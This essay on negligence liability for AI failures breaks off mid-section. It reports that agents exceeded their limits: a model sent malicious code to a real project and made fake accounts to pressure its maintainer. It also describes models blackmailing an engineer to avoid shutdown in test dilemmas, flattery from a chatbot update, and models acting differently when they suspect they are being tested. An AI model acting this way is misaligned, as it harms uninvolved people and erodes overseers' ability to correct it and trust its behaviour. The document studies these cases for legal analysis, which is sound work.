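A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. To reproduce a failure, a developer can turn off most of the randomness and repeat the identical request. That helps less with an agent that was using the live internet, because the websites it visited will have changed.

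The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) later reported that the attempt had caused no real-world harm.

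The models probably misbehaved at different rates, but suppose that each run had the same 10-in-122 chance of going wrong. One run would have missed the problem 92 percent of the time, and ten runs would have missed it 43 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent would have taken about 35 runs. A court deciding whether a developer tested its model with reasonable care would therefore need to ask how many times the developer ran each test, as well as what it tested. If Delta is right, testing on one computer would have been enough to reveal a bug like CrowdStrike's.

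Investigators who can't repeat an event can still measure how often something like it happens. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Agent systems summarise their earlier work when the record gets too long. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from there in a simulated environment. This meant they could add facts and see whether the model behaved differently, which is similar to what a court asks about factual causation.

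In simulations of a single incident, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed sample, even when it was given up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. This makes it unlikely that the model attacked just because it had too little information, which a developer might otherwise argue to shift the blame to its customer. Although the simulations cover only one incident, few victims of an ordinary accident could get such direct evidence of what would have happened under different conditions.

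### Fixing it

A programmer can often fix a bug without disturbing the rest of the program. Developers mostly fix a model by training it further, which changes weights that also affect other behavior. The model may then do badly on a prompt the developers didn't think of, even if it does well on every prompt they try. This makes it harder for a plaintiff with a design-defect claim to propose a better design, and it also affects negligence claims over failures the developer already knew about.

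*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt at a repair. Anthropic had found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this only reduced the average rate of misbehavior across three tests from 22 percent to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons for resisting reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much data of that kind reduced it to about 1 percent.

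The researchers got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text by training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, and the model trained on them also did better on a separate assessment of its general behavior. Training on close imitations of the tests had not carried over in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such imitations, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

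In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent.

A plaintiff could use these results to argue that a safer design was possible without much data. The developer would reply that nobody knew this when it released the model. The results also give a court reason to distrust a good score on the test that first revealed a problem. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such a test risky because it can hide misalignment without reducing it much elsewhere. A model is misaligned when it pursues something its developer and user did not want. The researchers also cannot rule out bad behavior in situations their own tests don't cover.

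Repairs can work well for familiar problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the fixes did not reduce the models' capabilities, while Chen and colleagues claim only to have largely preserved them. Either way, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have reduced a failure on this list. But other people had already defined these failures and built public benchmarks to measure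 them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

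AISI's researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed the behavior behind the July incident. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party 60 percent of the time. The rate was 0.3 percent for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, which could explain the improvement. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it wrote that the responses it received were fabricated.

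### Specifying what counts as a failure

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram points out in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* that a program always does what it does, so it can have a bug only relative to a separate description of what it should do. For accounting software, that description might be a list of sums it has to get right. AI developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as Claude's constitution. Checking a model against these is much harder, because it takes judgment to decide whether an answer was honest or suitably cautious.

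The kind of product defect a plaintiff can allege could depend on whether such a document counts as a specification. Suppose a developer promises that its agent will never attack uninvolved people, and the agent does. The victim could allege a manufacturing defect, arguing that the promise described the intended design and the agent departed from it. The developer would answer that the promise was only a goal, which its design failed to meet. That answer fits current American law better, so the victim would be left with a design defect claim, which is harder to prove.

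A written instruction also controls a model less reliably than code controls an ordinary program. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to Mythos 5's summary that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that developers would more often put such an instruction in the user's request or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Even so, a deployer would be unwise to rely on a written prohibition alone.

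Asking a model what it would do is not a reliable test either. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed the same gap. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers suspect that a drive to finish the task biased its reasoning, but they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

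### Limiting the possible harm

Timberline's software could produce a wrong price, but it could not have opened fake accounts in a rival contractor's name. A general-purpose agent can do almost anything its tools allow, so it can cause more kinds of harm. The harm is not necessarily larger, since a single CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world. But the greater variety makes proximate cause harder to show, because the kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

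Testing can't fully rule out rare harmful behavior in an AI model. To be 95 percent confident that a model does something harmful less than once in a million conversations, a developer would need about three million test conversations without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for conversations like the ones tested.

The software around a model is easier to control than the model itself. A deployer can restrict which websites an agent reaches, withhold passwords and require a person to approve payments. These restrictions are conventional code, so engineers can inspect and test them. AISI had given its agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. It now says test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly. A court could decide whether a deployer's restrictions were reasonable without knowing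 anything about the model's weights, which strongly supports the bug analogy.

### AI failures with ordinary causes

Some widely reported AI failures had little to do with how the models were trained. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds instructions and posts to the model. For 16 hours, the update had caused Grok to receive old instructions not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI removed the code and said the problem was independent of the underlying model.

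This explanation is a little too convenient for xAI. Telling a model to match the tone of a conversation isn't the same as telling it to praise Hitler, and a model with different training might have handled the same instructions better. Still, xAI could name the change that set off the behavior and say how long it had been active, which is the kind of evidence courts are used to seeing in negligence cases.

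Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three fairly conventional bugs, found after users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic had been sending some requests to the wrong servers, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a flaw in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for chips, interfered with the choice of words. The model's weights were not at fault, but the bugs were still hard to reproduce because the symptoms varied between servers and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An inconsistent failure therefore does not prove that the training was at fault.

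OpenAI traced another failure to a training decision. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later said that the update's combined changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had released the update even though some of its testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company's formal tests had looked good, but none of them measured flattery.

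The GPT-4o update contained no faulty line of code. A lawyer could still argue ordinary negligence from OpenAI's account of the update, because it describes a decision, a missing test and a warning that the company overrode.

### Ordinary software can be unpredictable too

Even tiny programs can behave in ways that nobody expects. Wolfram studies Turing machines, minimal models of a computer that follow a short table of rules. One of them seems to add 1 to any number it is given, until it is given 7 and returns 9. A slightly larger machine adds 1 correctly to every number up to 62, then turns 63 into 72. Wolfram argues that the only way to find out what many programs will do in a particular case is to run them.

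This is good evidence against the idea that conventional software is predictable and AI isn't. But Wolfram's machines give the same wrong answer to 7 every time, and he can explain exactly how the error arises. He can also prove that some similar machines never make a mistake, while nobody can offer a comparable proof that a chatbot will never encourage a suicide.

Some AI failures may also be more predictable than they look. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that the court cases chatbots invent are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than random glitches. They built a very simplified mathematical model of how a chatbot chooses its next piece of text. In their example, the model produces six pieces of correct legal analysis, then switches to fabrication at a step they can calculate.

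The calculation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose the numbers that represent correct law and falsehood, and with those numbers any long enough run of correct law ends in fabrication. Lawyers keep filing fake cases, which is a better reason to expect them. Restrepo and colleagues list incidents in the United States, Canada and Australia. Developers can therefore anticipate this kind of error without knowing which answer will contain it, though whether that is enough for liability is a separate legal question.

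### Three kinds of AI failure

For a court, knowing how far anyone can trace a particular AI failure is more useful than deciding whether AI is really software. AI failures fall into three kinds, based on how traceable they are.

Coding or configuration faults are in the code, settings or written instructions around the model, not in its weights. Anthropic's three server bugs are clear examples. Grok's posts also resulted from such a fault, if xAI's account is right. The bug analogy is most accurate for these failures, because an engineer can identify the fault, fix it and test the fix.

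Traceable training faults come from an identifiable choice about a model's data, rewards or safety training. Examples include GPT-4o's flattery and mislabeled scans in a medical training set. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests now counts too, because Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for it and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of Claude using tools to act on its own. A plaintiff can build a case around such a choice, but still has to show that a reasonable developer would have chosen differently at the time.

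In failures with no identified cause, the misbehavior is clear but nobody has shown which decision produced it. Mythos 5's attack is currently an example. AISI's researchers suspect that the model's training favored completing tasks too strongly, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained it. Further research might trace the attack to a training fault, as happened with the blackmail. A victim may also be unable to identify a cause that the developer already knows.

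One incident can involve more than one kind of failure. AISI configured its agents to have open internet access, and anyone can examine that choice, but nobody has established why Mythos 5 used the access to attack a stranger.

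## Duty and reasonable care

A victim can win a negligence case without explaining why a model misbehaved. The court asks whether the developer or deployer owed the victim a duty of care, and whether its conduct met the standard of reasonable care.

### When a company owes care to strangers

Duty is usually easy to establish. In American tort law, anyone whose activities put other people at risk of physical harm owes them reasonable care. This duty does not come from a contract, as an article on the legal site Lawfare explains, so a company can owe it to someone who has never heard of its product. A developer whose model steers a car owes care to pedestrians, and so does the deployer in its own decisions, such as where to let the car drive. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concludes that the duty already applies to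 AI developers, even without special legislation.

As an exception to the general duty of care, people generally have no duty to stop someone else from harming a stranger, unless, for example, they made the danger worse. A developer could rely on this rule when a criminal misuses its model. Most American courts would still hold a careless developer liable if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, according to Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, but states may disagree about this, as they do about misused guns. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, adds that some courts might find no duty to distant victims of a free AI service if nobody could have foreseen them when the developer released it.

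A larger gap is that negligence law often does not cover purely financial or emotional harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the example of a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and says seemingly intelligent things about the market, and a listener loses money by trading on them. The trader owes the listener nothing under the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. The same rule would protect a developer whose carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Duties to avoid emotional harm are also narrow, so a child whom a chatbot drew into sexualized conversations might have no negligence claim for severe distress.

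Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. A general duty to avoid emotional harm would be too broad, because it might let users sue a company for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to. The narrower duty seems sensible, but it would extend the law, so anyone who thinks it necessary can't also claim that existing negligence law is enough.

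### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). The law requires the precaution if

B < P × L

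The earlier calculation about missed tumors was a version of this. When a precaution reduces a risk without eliminating it, P is how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is testing AI agents that can hack. An isolated test network would cost $2 million and prevent a breakout that could do $500 million of damage. The developer has to build the network if the chance of a breakout is above 0.4 percent, because the expected loss is then more than the network costs. At a 1 percent chance, for example, the expected loss is $5 million, while at 0.01 percent it is only $50,000.

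Nobody can estimate P well enough to say which side of that line a real developer is on. AISI's July 2026 tests measured how often its agents took unsanctioned action, but not how often such an action would cause a $500 million loss. Models also differ so much that experience with the last one is a poor guide to the next. P depends on the period chosen, too. A 0.01 percent chance of a breakout in each test adds up to about 1 percent over 100 tests, so two experts who agree about the risk could still give the jury opposite answers. Judges can exclude an expert's opinion if it rests on speculation, which may keep any figure for P out of the trial.

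The uncertainty matters less for cheap precautions. If the developer could have cut off the agents' internet access for $20,000 with new settings, it should have done so under either estimate. A plaintiff's lawyer will therefore usually do better by finding a simple step the developer skipped than by arguing that it should have built a different kind of model.

Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, asks them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Jurors already know that the harm happened, which can make it seem more likely than it did beforehand. They also hear about what other companies do, what the defendant promised, and what its tests found.

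### Custom, company policies and test results

If most of an industry takes a precaution, failing to take it is strong evidence of negligence. Following the custom helps a defendant but is not a complete defense. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt available equipment.

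*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that, for the same reason, courts can already give weight to voluntary standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Choi is less hopeful about that framework because it leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgment, and because NIST acknowledges in it that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure risk. Choi's criticism is convincing, since a court could use a document without thresholds to find that a developer should have tested its model, but not to decide whether ten test runs were enough.

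More specific customs may be starting to form. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI now reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic also held back a model in April because of its hacking abilities.

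Two companies' decisions, each based on the company's own standards, don't establish an industry practice. Still, someone suing a rival that released a model after it failed similar tests could cite them to show that waiting was practical. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence with safety measures the defendant adopted after an accident. The November rules would therefore not show that OpenAI was negligent in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but they could help someone injured by a later model.

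A company's internal policies are evidence of what it thought was safe, but they usually don't set the legal standard. If they did, a company with strict rules could lose a case that a company with no rules would win. A jury may still judge a company harshly for breaking its own policies, especially if employees objected.

*Raine*, the California suit over a teenager's suicide, shows how both sides can use a testing record without requiring a jury to understand a model's weights. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI responded that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

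Jurors will still need experts to tell them whether the tests were good. The ordinary standard requires the same level of care from everyone who does the same kind of work. Choi writes that a hobbyist who trains models would have to know what any reasonably prudent AI modeler knows, but that nobody would have to use cutting-edge research before it was well established. The training method that Kutasov and colleagues published in May 2026 was therefore not part of reasonable care in 2025, but it could become part of the standard if other developers find that it works.

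Courts are more lenient with doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their field. Following a recognized minority approach is enough to avoid liability. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI better while methods are changing so fast. Adopting it would be new for American courts, which have been unwilling to recognize computer malpractice. Developers might also regret asking for it, because the economic loss rule, one of the software industry's best defenses, does not apply to professional malpractice.

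### Three state safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful models, but none of these laws lets the victim of an AI accident sue for a violation.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Certain employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar penalties, and under *Section 1427* (2026) it creates no private right of action. Illinois's SB 315 also expressly rules one out, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The legislators could have allowed private suits. Ramakrishnan points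 out that California's separate law on companion chatbots does let some injured people sue.

The safety laws could still help a victim who sues for negligence. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place, as does *Section 1424* (2026) of the New York act. Under negligence per se, a plaintiff can show carelessness by proving that the defendant broke a safety statute, if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. The statute itself does not have to give victims a right to sue. If a developer's framework promised to test agents on an isolated network and the developer did not, it may have broken the law as well as its own policy. The developer would reply that legislators meant to inform the public and left enforcement to the state, and a court might agree.

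This route applies only to very large risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The $500 million breakout in the earlier example would fall below these thresholds, as would each of the suicides behind the lawsuits against OpenAI. The framework rules also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a capable model can fall outside them if its developer trained it efficiently. Because a developer has to keep the promises in its framework, it also has a reason to make them vague.

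The information these laws produce may be more useful to plaintiffs than the penalties. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, expects consumers to use companies' disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. A negligence plaintiff could use them too. SB 53 also includes a finding that the major developers have already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", which a lawyer could quote to show industry custom. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but a plaintiff who has sued can ask the developer for relevant documents.

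Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must report any material departures from the law's framework requirements and assess the company's internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. An unfavorable audit would give a plaintiff a professional opinion written before the accident by someone with no stake in the lawsuit. A favorable one would help the developer, although complying with a standard doesn't prove that a company was careful enough. New York's law also expressly allows developers to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

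### The case for negligence

Much of the scholarship on AI liability favors a stricter rule than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations, because AI models have so many uses and can do harm in so many ways. Product liability generally depends on someone selling or distributing a product, but negligence also covers a developer that lets thieves steal a model or whose agents escape during an internal test. Under negligence, a court can also consider whether the company was careful without first deciding whether the model was a product.

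Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence accounts better for public benefits. A model that finds security flaws may protect thousands of organizations that pay its developer nothing. If the developer had to pay for every crime committed with the model, it might withhold the model even when the public would be better off having it. A court applying negligence law can count those benefits in the developer's favor.

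Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on socially useful AI, out of a similar concern. He told Axios that negligence can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. That comparison is encouraging for victims with financial losses, because courts have made an exception to the economic loss rule in some data breach cases.

Ramakrishnan also makes an argument about disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 percent risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose one of three safety programs to reduce that risk. The last two columns below follow from Ramakrishnan's figures, assuming the developer can lose no more than its assets.

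| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected liability | Cost plus expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic program because it has the lowest total cost. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced program if it expected a court to accept that program as reasonable care, because it would then spend $50 million and owe no damages.

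Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but a developer would rather accept a total cost of $60 million with the basic program than spend $200 million to be free of liability. Yet the Hand formula clearly requires the comprehensive program, which would prevent another $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million. In this example, negligence does better than strict liability only if the court requires less care than it should. A developer might still choose the best program to protect its reputation, or because its managers do not want to cause a catastrophe.

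Choi defends negligence for a different reason, which is that a negligence case examines how people designed, tested and maintained the system. Product liability and strict liability direct attention to the machine, as does the EU's AI Act when it sets rules according to computing power. Choi argues that this lets engineers distance themselves from harm they cause. Negligence fits the bug analogy well because it treats an AI failure as the result of somebody's work. But Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) recommends strict liability for the immediate term, followed by a professional or ordinary negligence standard as AI becomes an established part of society.

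Because proving what those people did wrong can be expensive, Ramakrishnan proposes a behavioral malfunction doctrine. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, for example, the jury could infer, without further evidence of a mistake, that the developer had been careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Both versions resemble res ipsa loquitur, which judges already use for some accidents. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could make a similar inference when a self-driving car runs a red light.

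A very rare failure is weaker evidence of careless testing. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and does something terrible in one out of a million. Careful testing could easily miss a problem that rare, but the problem would still occur about 100 times a day after release. One terrible conversation would therefore be little evidence about the quality of the developer's testing, although a month of them would be good evidence that the developer was not monitoring its product properly.

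### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan takes seriously the objection from the LessWrong thread that fear of a negligence suit may discourage a developer from studying its model's dangers. Test results can help prove that a model caused an injury, and they can show that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive to avoid testing, but regulators can investigate them or require tests. American AI developers have much less oversight of this kind.

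Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. A developer liable regardless of fault could still face punitive damages if its records showed that it had ignored a danger, and it would still benefit from making causation hard to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model or to offer it only through servers that record its use. If a hacker uses a downloaded copy, the victims may never find out which model it was. That gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier release under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence a court could treat the choice itself as careless.

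Defenders of negligence liability can reply that courts may treat a failure to test as careless and give credit for a good testing record, like the one OpenAI relies on in *Raine*. This gives developers a reason to run well-known tests but little reason to invent new ones, because a jury is unlikely to blame a company for omitting a test that nobody had thought of. New tests may be the most valuable ones for a technology whose dangers are still poorly understood.

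The state safety laws help with catastrophic risks, because they require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. They do much less for ordinary harms. Ramakrishnan defends negligence but concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate and in some ways perverse. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for new legislation to have a government body or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate risks properly.

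### Being careful but doing too much

The other objection is that negligence law controls how carefully people do something but not how much they do it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the trip negligent if the driver drove well. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any accident and might take the shorter route.

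Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, makes a related argument about failures that current science cannot predict or prevent. Weil argues that a court has nothing to blame the developer for if no reasonable precaution would have stopped the failure. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have decided not to release the model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use.

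Ramakrishnan also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside an English ground. Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket at all where they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. His statement supports Ramakrishnan's point, but the club won because balls so rarely reached the road. A developer could likewise win if its model's failure had looked unlikely enough, which depends partly on how broadly a court describes the risk.

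Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had used the defense that worries Weil, which is to argue that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. A company that admitted releasing a model it could not make safe would risk punitive damages.

This answer works well in disputes about whether to release a model, but less well in disputes about how widely to use it. Suppose each AI agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing $10 million of damage, and no affordable precaution would reduce that chance. Each agent then does an expected $100 of harm a year. Under negligence law, a company that earns $60 a year from an extra agent will run it because the company expects to owe nothing, even though the agent costs other people more than it earns. A jury might decide that nobody should use such agents,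 but it is much less likely to decide that 1,000 of them were reasonable and 1,200 were too many.

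## Foreseeability when no one predicted the failure

A company has to take reasonable care only against risks that a reasonable person in its position would have anticipated. AI developers can't predict what a model will do in every situation, so after almost any accident they can truthfully say in their defense that nobody predicted the exact chain of events. The victim will answer that people had expected harm of this general kind for years. Both statements can be true, and existing law gives judges and juries considerable freedom to choose between them.

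### What judges and juries have to decide

In an American negligence case, foreseeability bears on duty, breach and proximate cause. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, describes how it applies to each when an AI agent injures someone.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. In most states, this depends partly on whether the defendant should have foreseen a risk to someone like the plaintiff. If the risk was not foreseeable, the judge can end the case before a jury hears it. According to a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, which Abungu relies on, most courts look closely at the particular injury or risk, while a handful ask only about the general danger. Courts in Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky have stopped considering foreseeability when deciding duty.

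The jury usually decides whether the defendant breached its duty, based on how likely and how serious the harm looked beforehand. The Hand formula uses the same two factors to measure risk. The exact injury doesn't matter to this decision. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They were equally negligent because they took the same risk, even though one owes far more in damages.

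The jury also usually decides proximate cause, based on what actually happened to the plaintiff. The injury must be of the same general kind as the risk the defendant carelessly created. A claim can fail because the type of injury was unexpected, because an unexpected chain of events led to it, or because the defendant had not put the victim at foreseeable risk.

### How the description can decide a case

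In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railroad guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales farther down the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have expected the guards' conduct to endanger someone standing so far away. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the public at large and that the remoteness of an injury is a question of proximate cause.

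Palsgraf's injury was foreseeable if the risk is described broadly, as the chance that careless handling of passengers and luggage could hurt people on the platform, but not if it is described narrowly, as the chance that the guards might damage a passenger's parcel.

In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an Australian case appealed to the Privy Council in London, a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and about two days later it caught fire. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but the Privy Council treated fire as a different kind of damage, so the wharf's owner lost. The owner might have won if the court had described the harm as damage to a wharf from spilled oil.

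The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and in 1966 they won. Their evidence persuaded the Privy Council that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have recognized a small but real risk of fire, and stopping the spill would have been easy. In the earlier lawsuit, the wharf's owner had a reason not to argue that fire was likely, because its own men had been welding there. The two lawsuits therefore ended with opposite findings on whether the fire was foreseeable, partly because the parties had proved different things about what a competent engineer would have known.

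In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went in and a lamp fell down the hole. Paraffin vapor exploded, and the boy fell in and was badly burned. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that it didn't matter how they came about. A year later, in *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*, England's Court of Appeal took a narrower view. A lid had slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later because of an unknown chemical reaction. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the burned worker lost.

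American courts don't have to follow these British decisions, but some have interpreted foreseeability just as broadly as the House of Lords did in *Hughes*. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone. The stone fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* addresses these cases with a risk standard, under which defendants are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. The standard appears in the volume on physical and emotional harm, which is separate from the one on products. In one example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, so the hunter isn't liable for the broken toe.

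This standard links the description of the harm to what the defendant did wrong, but it doesn't determine how broad that description should be. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that the Restatement leaves this to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

### An agent that switches on a stove

Abungu imagines a cloud-based agent that controls a home's thermostats, kitchen appliances and electric stove. While the resident sleeps, the agent switches on the stove and sets fire to something nearby. The resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation.

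Suppose the user had told the agent to keep the house warm, the heating had broken down, and the agent had used the stove instead. The developer's lawyer would ask whether a reasonable developer should have predicted that an agent would use a stove as a heater on the night the heating failed and someone had left a towel beside the burner, and the answer is almost certainly no. The resident's lawyer would ask whether software that can operate a stove might turn it on while nobody is watching and start a fire, and almost anyone would say yes.

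The resident has the better argument under the risk standard if the lawyer identifies the right mistake. If the developer was careless in letting the agent turn on a burner without asking anyone, an unattended fire is the risk that made this careless. It doesn't matter why the agent did it, just as it didn't matter in *Hughes* how the lamp caused the burns. But if the lawyer can prove only that the thermostat data was poorly secured, the fire is unrelated to the risk that made the poor security careless, just as the broken toe was unrelated to the danger of a shooting.

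This works well for the bug analogy, because the jury can decide what was foreseeable without understanding the agent's reasoning. But everyone knows what can go wrong with a stove, and it is much harder to say what harm a developer should expect from an agent with a web browser and a credit card.

### Whether autonomy defeats foreseeability

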